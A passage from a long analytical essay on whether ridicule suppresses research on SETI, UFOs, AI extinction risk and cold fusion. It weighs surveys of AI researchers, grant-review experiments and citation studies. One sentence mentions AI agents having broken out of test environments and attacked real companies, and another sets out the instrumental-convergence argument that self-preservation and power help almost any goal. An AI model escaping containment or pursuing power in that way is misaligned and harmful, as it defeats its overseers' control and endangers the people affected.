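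Respondents also feared more than tenure votes. Someone who would never vote against a colleague over UFOs may still joke about that colleague at lunch or score their grant proposal a little lower. A professor's fear of ridicule can therefore be accurate even if the tenure committee votes unanimously in their favor. Some respondents probably understated their own hostility, since few academics like to think they would end a career over a research topic.

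As with UFOs, psychologists' fear of speaking openly exceeds the average colleague's wish to punish them, though here the subjects cause offence instead of amusement. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* reports that professors had considerable fear of the consequences, especially social sanctions, of saying openly what they believed on controversial questions. Yet on average they didn't want to discourage research on any of these subjects, and had great contempt for colleagues who petition to retract papers on moral grounds.

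Money may matter as much as fear. According to Live Science, the respondents' answers suggested that competitive grants would be most likely to get them involved. This fits the history of SETI, which a lack of grants would have kept small even without ridicule. But a grant also shows colleagues that experts at a federal agency thought the work worth funding, so some respondents may have wanted the respectability as well as the money.

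The 7.4 per cent can't be applied to SETI without adjustment, because the question was about UAP and SETI scientists have spent decades persuading colleagues that their work is different. An astronomer who searches for radio signals uses an accepted instrument and publishes in ordinary astronomy journals. She probably faces fewer hostile votes than a UFO researcher, though the Yinglings and Bell didn't measure the difference.

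### What worries AI researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers yet. In June and July 2024 the team, from University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online and received 4,260 usable responses from at least 92 countries. About three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 respondents answered.

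Only 3.4 per cent of them named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and lost jobs (7.1 per cent). The researchers call the result a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

This is a weaker corrective than it looks, because no worry was common. Even the most common, malicious use, appeared in only about one answer in ten. The categories also overlap. Another 4 per cent of respondents worried about alignment and control, 2 per cent about advanced AI, 1.6 per cent about unspecified dangers to safety and 1 per cent about people losing control of their lives to machines. If all of these people had extinction in mind, and none of them fell into two categories, they would bring the total to 12 per cent. But many of them clearly had something else in mind. For example, one worry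 about alignment was that AI would be used for important decisions without anyone knowing whether it shares our interests, which might mean only a bad decision about a loan.

Ananya Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, explains that she sorted most of the answers by hand after automated methods proved unhelpful, and that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She describes concern about existential risk as having grown out of "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology". Someone sympathetic to the concern might have counted some borderline answers as expressing it, but could hardly have turned 3.4 per cent into a majority.

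### Asking for a number

AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, has asked AI researchers directly about extinction. Katja Grace has led its survey four times since 2016, and defends the method in the organisation's *FAQ*. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The invitation said the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team paid respondents $50, and 2,778 took part.

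Each respondent got one of three questions at random. The first was how likely it was that advances in AI would one day wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The second was about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third was about the next 100 years only.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent to the first question, so half the 1,321 people who answered it gave 5 per cent or more. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because some people gave very high probabilities. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

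The median answer was 5 per cent for the broad question but 10 per cent for one of the two narrower questions. A catastrophe that happens in a particular way, or within a particular century, can't be more likely than the same catastrophe in any way and at any time. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the medians still depend on wording in a way that probabilities shouldn't. Grace accepts that such answers are inconsistent and unreliable as forecasts.

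A 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute found a far bigger effect. Respondents asked for a percentage gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5 per cent, or 1 in 20. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

If AI researchers are like these people, "5 per cent" may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace replies that someone who believed the odds were one in a million would have typed 0 or 1. She also points out that many answers were well above 5 per cent, and that it would be odd to write 50 per cent and mean almost no chance. Her reply is persuasive for the high answers, but the exact number deserves little trust when people typed 5.

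### The dispute over method

Critics say the AI Impacts survey makes researchers look more frightened than they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made this criticism soon after the 2023 results came out. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey, and that asking for probabilities treated researchers as if they had a special ability to see the future. They think this hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science.

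The most serious worry is that people who fear AI were keener to answer. An extreme example of this kind of selection comes from a public event on AI risk at Harvard, where the organisers put a similar question to an audience that had chosen to come and hear about the danger. The median answer was around 50 per cent, ten times the AI researchers' figure.

Grace has good evidence against the objection that fearful researchers were more likely to respond. She looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people, and who are unlikely to have taken part out of fear. Their median estimate was also 5 per cent. Only about 10 per cent of all respondents said the subject was a particular interest. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit when they saw the word "extinction".

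Some sceptics may have chosen not to take part. In 2024 the team invited people who didn't want to participate to explain why, and 12 did. Two said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent effects they expected from such research, including long-term risks getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve people are far too few to show how common this objection was, but the two replies suggest that some researchers disapprove of the research itself.

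The two teams also disagree about response rates. Grace says that hers was 15 per cent and UCL's was 4 per cent, while O'Donovan and colleagues give theirs as 7.6 per cent. Both UCL figures are right. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7.6 per cent started the survey, 5.3 per cent finished it and 4.3 per cent are in the final data. Grace's 15 per cent also counts everyone who answered any question, so it should be compared with the 7.6 per cent. Her survey had a higher response rate and took more care to hide its subject, but more than four fifths of the people invited to each survey did not respond.

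### Why 3 per cent and 5 per cent don't conflict

UCL's 3.4 per cent is a share of people, whereas AI Impacts' 5 per cent is a probability that a typical person gave. The same researcher could contribute to both results without inconsistency, but journalists can easily set them against each other because both are small percentages about AI and extinction.

Answers to either survey could give a slightly unfair picture of a researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity some day and a 95 per cent chance that it will flood next year's elections with fake videos. If O'Donovan and colleagues asked for the one thing that worries her most, she might well write "misinformation", and they would record no concern about extinction. If Grace's team asked her for a probability of extinction, she would write 5 per cent, and a newspaper might report that she fears the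 end of the world.

An open question measures what comes to mind first. Its great strength is that it doesn't suggest an answer, but it leaves room for only one worry, and people tend to choose something they have seen happen. A direct question brings up a danger that respondents might not have thought of for months, so it can reveal a concern they wouldn't have volunteered, but it can also lead them to form an opinion on the spot. The UCL team found a similar difference within its own survey. When respondents could tick several harms from a list, they most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime, but they rarely mentioned use of data when they wrote down their own worries.

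Researchers' answers differ again when they are asked neither for a number nor for a single greatest worry. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that 78 per cent of them agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. It is easy to agree with a statement like that, and "catastrophic" includes outcomes much less severe than extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Bao and colleagues grouped people by how they saw AI's risks and benefits together. The largest group, 40.9 per cent, thought that both were high.

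The newest result comes from a survey reported in November 2026 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could want a slowdown because of jobs or cybercrime, so the result doesn't contradict UCL's 3.4 per cent. But the UCL survey is more than two years old, and its respondents answered before AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked real companies. Asked an open question today, researchers might well mention worries about control more often.

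### Stigma, unfamiliarity or disagreement?

Ridicule could make researchers express less concern than they feel, because they are ashamed to admit it. It probably had little direct effect on the surveys, since respondents answered without colleagues watching. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, the median probability for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was already 5 per cent, at about the time Krueger remembers colleagues openly mocking the idea.

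Some of the people who laughed may therefore have privately thought the danger was real, which would be another case of pluralistic ignorance. Or they may have entered 5 per cent just because they were asked for a number, and not thought about it again. People at conferences told Krueger they didn't really think about it, which fits the second explanation.

Ridicule could also act earlier, by giving people an image of the subject that stops them from looking into it. O'Donovan and colleagues print a few answers that show this image. One respondent was not worried about a rogue superintelligence "like in a HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario", a reference to the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films. Another complained that people talk about AI "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". But the first respondent also gave a reason, that people already do harm with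 much stupider systems, and the film references don't make that argument a bad one.

The evidence for unfamiliarity is more direct. Only 21 per cent of the experts in Field's survey had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Russell's and Bostrom's argument that staying switched on and gaining power would help a machine with almost any goal. This argument is one of the main reasons people give for fearing advanced AI. Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

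That doesn't prove that learning the ideas makes people worry, because people who are already worried read more about the subject. Some experts may also know the argument without knowing its name, since Russell made it in plain words. In Grace's survey, those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those given by people who hadn't, so thinking about the subject doesn't seem to reassure people or change the typical answer much.

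There is also good evidence of ordinary disagreement. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, without defining it. About half of the respondents agreed and a quarter disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry and 2 per cent named hype. Among those who didn't, the figures were 1 per cent and 10 per cent. These differences are to be expected, since someone who thinks that such machines aren't coming has no reason to worry about them and some reason to be annoyed by colleagues who talk about them.

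Even so, 95 per cent of the people who considered AGI inevitable named something else. Most of them presumably thought AGI would be controllable, far off, or less pressing than the harm people were already doing with AI. These views seem to explain most of the low figure, and unfamiliarity some of the rest. Stigma may have influenced any of these. A student who hears that only cranks expect superintelligence is less likely to read the arguments for it, and her scepticism is sincere by the time she answers a survey.

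### A tenure question for AI researchers

None of these surveys of AI researchers reports an answer to the question that the Yinglings and Bell asked professors about UFOs. We have estimates of how many AI researchers fear extinction, but not of how many would vote against a colleague for studying it, or expect others to. The first can't stand in for the second, because a professor who thinks the chance of extinction is zero may still respect a colleague who works on it, and one who thinks it is 10 per cent may still consider the work too vague to deserve tenure. Krueger told the Canadian parliament that researchers had feared for their careers, and a survey could have shown how many did and whether they were right.

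Such a survey would not be hard to design. Researchers could describe a tenure candidate with a good publication record to computer science professors, and tell a random group of them that the candidate studies how AI might cause human extinction. The others would read about an identical candidate who studies bias in hiring software, or faster ways to train a neural network. If 8 per cent would vote against the first candidate and 7 per cent against the others, the topic would hardly matter. The survey should also ask the professors how they think their colleagues would vote, to show whether they overestimate their colleagues' opposition.

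Some professors would not admit to punishing a colleague for a research topic, but a list experiment can estimate how many would do so without asking them directly. One group sees four research topics and says only how many of them would count against a candidate, not which ones. A second group does the same with those four topics plus AI extinction. If the first group's average is 0.50 and the second group's is 0.58, about 8 per cent of professors would hold work on AI extinction against a candidate. The method is imprecise, so it would need several thousand respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues got more than 4,000 without paying anyone.

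## Experiments and citation data: do reviewers penalise unusual or tainted work?

Professors' survey answers may not match how they score real applications. Some social scientists have run experiments inside grant competitions, and others have tracked citations before and after scandals. These studies come closer than any survey to showing cause and effect, but none of them concerns SETI or AI risk. Most come from medicine, so applying them to a ridiculed topic takes some guesswork.

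### Unusual proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran the experiment in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) at an American medical school, in a competition for research ideas on hormonal diseases. The competition drew 150 short proposals. The team recruited 142 accomplished medical researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. Evaluators scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact, without knowing who had written it or how others had scored it.

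To measure novelty, the team hired a librarian to label the proposals with the standard keywords that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. The average proposal got about 12 keywords, which form 66 pairs. The team checked which pairs had never appeared in any of about 21 million articles published since 1855, and rated a proposal as more novel if a larger share of its pairs were new.

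The most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, other things being equal. That is a large penalty, slightly more than the standard deviation of all the scores (2.6). It applied almost entirely to the most novel fifth of proposals. Among less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

The estimated penalty depends heavily on adjustments for the applicant's publications, the topic, the number of references and several other features. Without them, the penalty was only 0.25 points, which could be chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments make the comparison fairer, but they had the necessary data only for applicants from the host university, which left 689 scores on about 50 proposals. That is a small sample for so many adjustments, so I would trust the direction of the result more than its size.

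The team could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so the most novel ideas may really have been worse. The random assignment gives firmer support to the finding that evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. The nearest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did, perhaps because specialists notice more flaws. SETI proposals could therefore get lower scores from reviewers who know the field, even if those reviewers don't ridicule it.

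Novelty is also different from absurdity. A proposal about diabetes can combine keywords in an unprecedented way without seeming ridiculous. Radio SETI is over 60 years old and would hardly count as novel by this measure, whereas a proposal on AI extinction in 2014 probably would have. Early researchers on AI risk could therefore have met resistance because their work was new, regardless of any association with film robots.

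The experiment is also a reason to be careful with individual stories of rejection. Differences between proposals explained only 26 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between evaluators explained 19 per cent. A scientist whose SETI proposal gets a 3 can't tell whether the reviewer found the subject ridiculous, marks everyone harshly or was having a bad day. Still, scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject, according to earlier research cited by Boudreau and colleagues.

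### One low score on a panel

Funding agencies typically average their reviewers' scores. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) argues that this works against novel ideas, which are less likely to get high marks from everybody. Boudreau and colleagues, however, found no sign that evaluators disagreed more about novel proposals. A topic that some reviewers find funny and others don't might divide them more than novelty does.

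On many panels, reviewers also learn what the others think. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested how this affects them in two more medical competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After evaluators had scored a proposal, the team showed most of them a made-up range of scores, such as 2–5, said it came from other reviewers, and let them change their own scores.

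Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points relative to evaluators who saw scores similar to their own. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points. The top score was 8 in one competition and 9 in the other.

Part of this gap may come from the design. The team could show evaluators who had given very high scores only lower or similar ones, and those who had given very low scores only higher or similar ones. Evaluators who had given middling scores could be randomly shown either higher or lower ones. In that group, the drop was 0.63 points and the rise 0.56, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference widened to 0.16 points when the team adjusted for the original score, and to 0.40 when they compared reviews by the same evaluator, though only 305 reviews allowed that comparison. Evaluators clearly follow each other in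 both directions, but it is less certain that low scores influence them more than high ones.

Letting reviewers see each other's scores can hurt a project that only a few of them find laughable. Suppose five reviewers all give an ordinary project a 6. Four of them give a SETI project a 7, and the fifth, who thinks the whole subject is silly, gives it a 2, so both projects average 6. If the reviewers then see each other's scores and respond as they did in the experiments, the four supporters drop to 6.24, the fifth rises to 2.45, and the SETI project's average falls to about 5.5. The average would fall even if high and low scores had equal influence, because four reviewers would lower their scores and only one would raise theirs.

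This example probably exaggerates the damage. Lane and colleagues showed each evaluator a range of scores that seemed to come from several reviewers, whereas each of the four supporters would see three colleagues who agreed and one who didn't. Many evaluators also ignored the scores they saw. In the 160 cases where the invented range happened to match the real reviewers' scores, 40 evaluators lowered their own scores, 14 raised them and 106 didn't change them.

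The evaluators worked anonymously online, so they never heard anybody laugh. In a meeting, a joke might embarrass the project's supporters into silence or annoy them into defending it.

In the second competition, evaluators also explained their decisions. After they saw lower scores, 85 per cent of their comments were about the proposal itself, such as its methods or feasibility. The figure was 74 per cent after higher scores and 62 per cent after similar ones, when more people wrote only that they stood by their judgement. Lane and colleagues think that low scores sent evaluators back to look for weaknesses they had missed. If so, one reviewer could give a low score because the topic seemed ridiculous, and this could lead the others to find real faults, since most proposals have some. The written reviews would then list those faults without showing that ridicule had prompted the search.

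### Colleagues of disgraced scientists

Misconduct cases become public at a known time, so researchers can measure stigma by association among scientists by counting citations before and after. But fraud is a better reason for distrust than a silly-sounding topic, so studies of misconduct probably show more stigma than ridicule would produce.

Hussinger and Pellens, in *Guilt by association* (2019), used 36 cases in which the US Office of Research Integrity had found a medical researcher guilty of misconduct. They identified 856 people who had published with these researchers in the previous five years but had no part in the tainted work. A study of Hollywood during the Red Scare gave them the idea that such co-authors might suffer. It found that actors got fewer film roles if they had worked with someone who was later blacklisted.

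For comparison, Hussinger and Pellens chose similar scientists whose co-authors had not produced tainted work. For each case, they matched a grant that had funded the tainted work with another of the same type, year and length from the same branch of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They then picked a random author whose work the second grant had supported, and used these authors' 1,149 earlier collaborators as the control group.

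After the findings came out, papers that the innocent collaborators had written without the guilty scientist got 8 to 9 per cent fewer citations than expected from the control group's record. The least-cited quarter of collaborators lost 34 per cent, while the most-cited quarter had no significant loss.

In Retraction Watch's *Work with someone who later commits misconduct?* (2017), the two economists said that their result is causal "as long as we believe in the assumptions of our statistical models". One assumption looks doubtful to me, because they counted citations to the papers each person published in a given year, and so compared papers from before the scandal with different papers from after it. Someone who has just lost a collaborator might write weaker papers, which would get fewer citations even without any stigma. The collaborators published as many papers as before, but that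 doesn't show that the quality stayed the same.

Tracking citations to existing papers avoids this problem. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, found that when a journal retracts a scientist's paper, citations to their earlier, unretracted papers fall by 10 per cent on average. They think readers reasonably conclude that the earlier work was mediocre too.

Reputation protects people here as well. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes a 2019 study by Jin and colleagues of scientists who had co-written a retracted paper. The most eminent tenth lost hardly any citations to their other work, while the rest lost significantly more. If ridicule works the same way, it is a greater risk for a doctoral student than it was for an eminent scientist like Martin Rees.

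A 2025 study examined how a scandal unrelated to the correctness of scientists' research affects their citations. According to Rion (2025), in *Does the Scientific Community Sanction Sexual Misconduct*, Widmann, Rose and Chugunova followed 210 scientists at American universities who were publicly accused of sexual misconduct between 1998 and 2019. They compared citations to papers the accused had published before the allegations with citations to other articles in the same journal issues. *The Scientific Community Sanctions Sexual Misconduct* (190researchblog) reports that other scientists cited the accused less after the allegations became public.

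The papers were the same as before, so something other than quality must have affected what colleagues cited. Some may have cut citations as a punishment rather than out of embarrassment. But those closest to the accused in the co-author network cut their citations most, and the effect was particularly strong among men. 190researchblog links this to guilt by association. People close to the accused have the most to lose from seeming loyal, just as astrobiologists had more reason than chemists to worry about SETI's reputation.

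### Tainted subjects

A scientist who studies aliens has usually done nothing wrong, so the more relevant question is whether a whole subject can become tainted. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, examined what happened to research on similar subjects after journals retracted 1,104 biomedical papers. They used keywords to find about 60,000 related papers, all published before the retraction, and left out any that shared an author with the retracted paper. They compared each related paper with the articles printed immediately before and after it in the same journal issue, which were about other subjects.

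Citations to the related papers fell by about 6 per cent relative to neighbouring papers in the journal, and kept falling in later years. Scientists also published fewer new papers on the affected subjects, and NIH funding for those subjects fell even more sharply.

Scientists may have a sensible reason to cite related papers less after a retraction, because if an exciting result turns out to be false, the subject may be a dead end. To test this explanation, the team compared retractions for fraud with retractions for honest mistakes, looking only at retracted papers whose results were completely unreliable. Related papers lost 7.8 per cent of their citations after fraud, but on average they lost none after honest mistakes. A false result is equally useless to other scientists in both cases, so the difference suggests that people were avoiding the taint of fraud.

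Academics also reacted much more strongly than scientists at companies. Azoulay and colleagues assume that company scientists care less about their standing among academics, which seems plausible.

Neither comparison is conclusive. A fraud may get more publicity than a mistake and make readers wonder who else in the field is cheating. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge in the summary of an earlier version that they can't rule out that scientists were simply learning about a field's weak foundations.

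The papers closest in subject to the retracted one lost the most citations. If ridicule spreads in the same way, SETI scientists have reason to be wary of UFO research. But related papers lost only 6 per cent of their citations, compared with 69 per cent for the retracted paper itself, and few careers would end over a loss that small. The fall in funding would matter more to a field as small as SETI.

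### The Sagan effect

Scientists sometimes use the term "Sagan effect" for the belief that popularizers are poor researchers, or that colleagues will treat them as such. The term refers to Carl Sagan, the astronomer whom the National Academy of Sciences rejected, but it concerns fame rather than the study of aliens.

Jensen and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically*, examined the publications, career recognition, and work with the public and industry of several thousand scientists across many disciplines at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Scientists who worked with the public or industry performed better academically than those who didn't. This contradicts the idea that people turn to the public because they have failed at research. The paper cites a Royal Society survey in which most British scientists thought popularization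 should wait until the "real" work was done.

The result doesn't show that outreach helps a career, because successful scientists get more invitations to speak, and energetic people may do both more research and more outreach. CNRS researchers also generally have permanent posts, so the data can't show what happens to a young scientist who appears on television while looking for a job.

Ordinary outreach is also unlike most of Sagan's, because giving a talk at a school doesn't make a physicist more famous than their colleagues. The French data make a general penalty for speaking to the public unlikely, but colleagues could still resent a celebrity, or a scientist who talks to the public about extraterrestrials.

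### Changing one line

An experiment could test the giggle factor directly by sending reviewers applications that are identical except for one line stating the aim. An astronomer might propose to search old telescope data for stars that give off more infrared light than expected. The aim would be to find dust around young stars in one version and waste heat from alien technology in the other. An AI researcher might propose a way to detect when a system is hiding what it does, with the aim of making office software more reliable in one version and preventing human extinction in the other.

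Each project needs a third version, because reviewers might mark down the alien version for being speculative or the extinction version for promising too much, and neither reaction is ridicule. Its aim should be equally speculative or grand but not remind reviewers of a film. The astronomer could be looking for traces of an undiscovered kind of dark matter, and the AI researcher could be trying to prevent an accidental nuclear war. If the alien version scored lower than the dark matter version, the giggle factor would be a much better explanation, although some reviewers might sincerely think the dark matter search more promising.

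Even a small penalty would matter. If a funder supported one proposal in six, and average scores varied as much as in Boudreau and colleagues' competition, losing half a point would cut a typical applicant's chance of a grant from 17 per cent to about 9 per cent.

Researchers would need roughly 420 reviews of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point penalty. About 180 would be enough if each reviewer scored several proposals, because the researchers could then adjust for how harshly each reviewer marks. At that rate, testing three versions of two projects would take about 1,100 reviews, half as many as Boudreau and colleagues collected. A funder would have to agree to mislead its reviewers, but Lane and colleagues set a precedent when they showed reviewers invented scores in medical competitions.

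The same reviewers could then see a low score from a supposed colleague. Half of them would see it with a reasoned objection, and the other half with a joke about little green men or the *Terminator*. If the joke lowered their own scores as much as the objection did, that would suggest ridicule can sway reviewers as much as a reasoned argument can.

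## Whether ridicule is a reasonable filter for bad ideas

Scientists can't examine every strange claim, and most strange claims are false. Laughing at an idea and moving on takes almost no time. If false ideas are usually funnier than true ones, laughing may be a sensible shortcut, though Huw Price argues that it is dangerous for some subjects.

### How the trap works

A subject in Price's reputation trap may have deserved its bad name at first. But most scientists then avoid it to protect their own standing. New results come only from people whose reputations have already suffered, and other scientists don't read their work, so the subject keeps its bad name whatever the results are.

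He thinks the reasoning in such a trap is circular. Physicists ignore recent cold fusion experiments because they "know" that the subject is pseudoscience, and they know this because other laboratories failed to repeat the original experiment in 1989. But a failure to repeat an experiment justifies only a provisional verdict, and the recent experiments are the kind of evidence that might overturn it. The trap also discourages criticism of it, since anyone who says that scientists dismissed a subject too quickly sounds like a defender of that subject.

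Price accepts that reputation usually works well as quality control, and that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. Scientists who wrongly dismiss an idea often accept it eventually. Other scientists ridiculed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren for saying that a bacterium caused stomach ulcers, but the two men later won a Nobel Prize. Patients presumably had to wait longer for better treatment as a result. If the idea had been a warning about a new route to a pandemic, the same delay might have led to millions of deaths.

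Price sums up his principle as "High stakes/low bar". He takes it from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that people should consider the consequences of being wrong when deciding how much error to tolerate. Emergency doctors, for example, examine many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than an unnecessary examination.

### When a check is worth its cost

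Suppose checking a claim takes 1 unit of effort, and missing a true one does as much harm as wasting 1,000 units. If the claim has a probability *p* of being true, ignoring it does 1,000 × *p* units of harm on average. Checking is worthwhile when that is more than 1, or when *p* is above 0.1 per cent. A scientist could be 99.8 per cent sure that a claim is false and still have good reason to check it.

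Price suggested a much higher probability threshold for cold fusion, 5 per cent, which he thought nobody could object to. At that probability, checking is worthwhile if the loss from missing a true claim would be more than 20 times the cost of the check. A new source of clean energy would be worth vastly more than 20 times the cost of some laboratory experiments. His critics accepted the principle but thought the probability was far below 5 per cent, so they disagreed with him more about physics than about how to treat risky ideas.

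The calculation assumes that a check gives a clear answer. If an experiment would detect a real effect only one time in ten, the probability that the effect is real has to be above 1 per cent, not 0.1 per cent, for the experiment to be worth running.

The number of claims is a bigger problem. Imagine 10,000 strange claims, of which 10 are true. Checking them all takes 10,000 units of effort and saves 10,000, so there is no net gain, and no profession has time for that many checks anyway. If scientists first laugh off 90 per cent of the false claims and half of the true ones, 999 false claims and 5 true ones remain. Checking these takes about 1,000 units and saves 5,000. With time for only 1,000 checks, scientists would find one true claim on average if they chose at random, and about five if they laughed first.

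A crude filter can therefore be useful even if it rejects half of the true ideas, but only if false ideas attract more ridicule than true ones. If scientists laughed off 90 per cent of the true claims as well as 90 per cent of the false ones, the remaining claims would be no more likely to be true than the original 10,000. The worry is that this happens with SETI and asteroids, because people seem to laugh at them on account of films and tabloids, which have little to do with whether the ideas are right.

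Limited attention is a good reason to ignore most odd claims, but not to punish the few people who look at them. Scientists who skip an article on cold fusion save an hour. If they also think less of a colleague who reads it, they save no more time, and they become less likely to hear from that colleague if skipping it was a mistake.

Anyone can make an unlikely claim seem worth checking by exaggerating its importance. If missing a true claim would be a million times worse than making an unnecessary check, the check is worthwhile even at a probability of one in a million, and hardly anybody can tell a one-in-a-million idea from a one-in-a-billion idea. Price says he isn't sure how to free neglected subjects from the trap without "opening the floodgates".

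### Rossi and the neutrinos

Price's test case is cold fusion. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, gave off more heat than chemistry could explain. Many laboratories failed to get the same result, though a small group of researchers kept working on it.

In 2011 Price and a physicist friend argued about which of two unlikely claims from Italy was more believable, and bet a dinner on it. A team of respected physicists had reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. Andrea Rossi, an engineer from Bologna, said he had a cold fusion reactor that produced useful amounts of heat. The friend thought the neutrinos more believable because of who had reported them. Price thought Rossi's claim more believable, because faster-than-light neutrinos would overturn relativity, whereas Rossi's reactor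 required only an unknown way to release energy that everyone agrees is in the atom.

The neutrino claim collapsed the next year, when the result was traced to a loose optical cable. Rossi's claim lasted much longer. Swedish and Italian physicists tested his device and reported more heat than chemistry could explain, and Tom Darden, a respected American industrialist, backed him. In late 2015 Price thought that fraud and persistent error were both becoming less likely. In 2016 the expert appointed to judge a year-long test reported that Rossi's reactor had produced many times more energy than it used. Darden's company was not convinced and refused to pay an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, then settled out of court in 2017. By 2019 Price accepted that there was evidence of dishonesty.

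Price had also bet several critics, at long odds, that within three years either Rossi or a rival inventor, Robert Godes of Brillouin Energy in California, would have fairly convincing evidence of a working device. In March 2019 he still thought it "greatly more likely than not" that Godes had one. A few months later, the three physicists judging the bets ruled that neither man had produced such evidence.

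Rossi's reputation was informative, since anyone who had dismissed him because of his chequered past, without reading a single test report, would have been closer to the truth than a distinguished philosopher who followed the case for years. But the neutrino case supports Price. Ridicule can help a bad idea survive by driving away the people best able to refute it. Physicists took the neutrino claim seriously, looked for the mistake and found it quickly. Few of them bothered with Rossi, and he kept attracting attention and money for years.

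### The searches that followed

Google began funding cold fusion research at several universities in the mid-2010s and spent $10 million on it. The researchers reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect, but they couldn't rule it out because they hadn't created the conditions that its supporters consider necessary. They did develop better instruments for measuring heat and better ways of packing metals with hydrogen.

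Price's reasoning implies that this money was well spent. If practical cold fusion would be worth $1 trillion to the world, a decisive $10 million search is worth its cost as long as the chance that practical cold fusion is possible is at least 1 in 100,000. If the search had only a one-in-ten chance of detecting a real effect, that threshold would rise to 1 in 10,000.

Google's involvement made cold fusion safer for other scientists to study. Carl Gotzmer, chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory, said that earlier researchers had considered it "a career ender", and that the *Nature* paper had prompted his group to assemble a team from several government laboratories. The European Union awarded two grants totalling about €9.7 million. A team at NASA reported a way to make deuterium fuse inside a metal, but one member, Lawrence Forsley, insisted that it was "*not* cold fusion". Forsley had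 long belonged to the cold fusion community, so this looks like boundary work.

In October 2021 ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for speculative research, held a workshop on cold fusion. The agency described a stalemate in which researchers couldn't get enough funding without convincing evidence, and couldn't get convincing evidence without enough funding. In 2023 it awarded a total of $10 million to eight projects. Wright describes the same stalemate in SETI.

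The most notable recent result came in August 2025 from the Canadian group of Curtis Berlinguette, who had led the work for Google. His team fired deuterium at a palladium target and found that using electrochemistry to load more deuterium into the metal raised the fusion rate by about 15 per cent. Physicists already accepted that deuterium fuses when it hits a target fast enough, and the device used far more energy than it released. The experiment is respectable science on a subject most physicists once avoided, but it doesn't confirm Fleischmann and Pons's claim of excess heat.

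Price was much more hopeful. In January 2022 he gave at least 80 per cent odds that Clean Planet, a Japanese company, had devices producing heat that chemistry couldn't explain. He argued that a chart of the company's progress had to reflect real results, a gross error or a deception, and he thought the last two unlikely. Clean Planet's partner, a boiler manufacturer, planned to sell a product in 2023, but the public demonstration that would have settled the matter didn't take place that year.

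Price also made too much of a 2004 review for the energy department, in which one of 18 reviewers found the evidence completely convincing. He pointed out that this was more than 5 per cent of them, but the share of experts who believe a claim isn't the probability that it is true. If 17 of 18 doctors say that a lump is harmless, the patient doesn't have a 1 in 18 chance of cancer.

His more modest claim, that cold fusion deserved a proper look, still holds despite these mistakes. The judges who ruled against him on the bets were more open to it than some of his opponents were. Scientists have now looked, at a tiny cost compared with the possible benefit, and the case for cold fusion as an energy source is still weak. They could have learned much of this sooner if the subject had been less embarrassing.

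### What a search that finds nothing can teach

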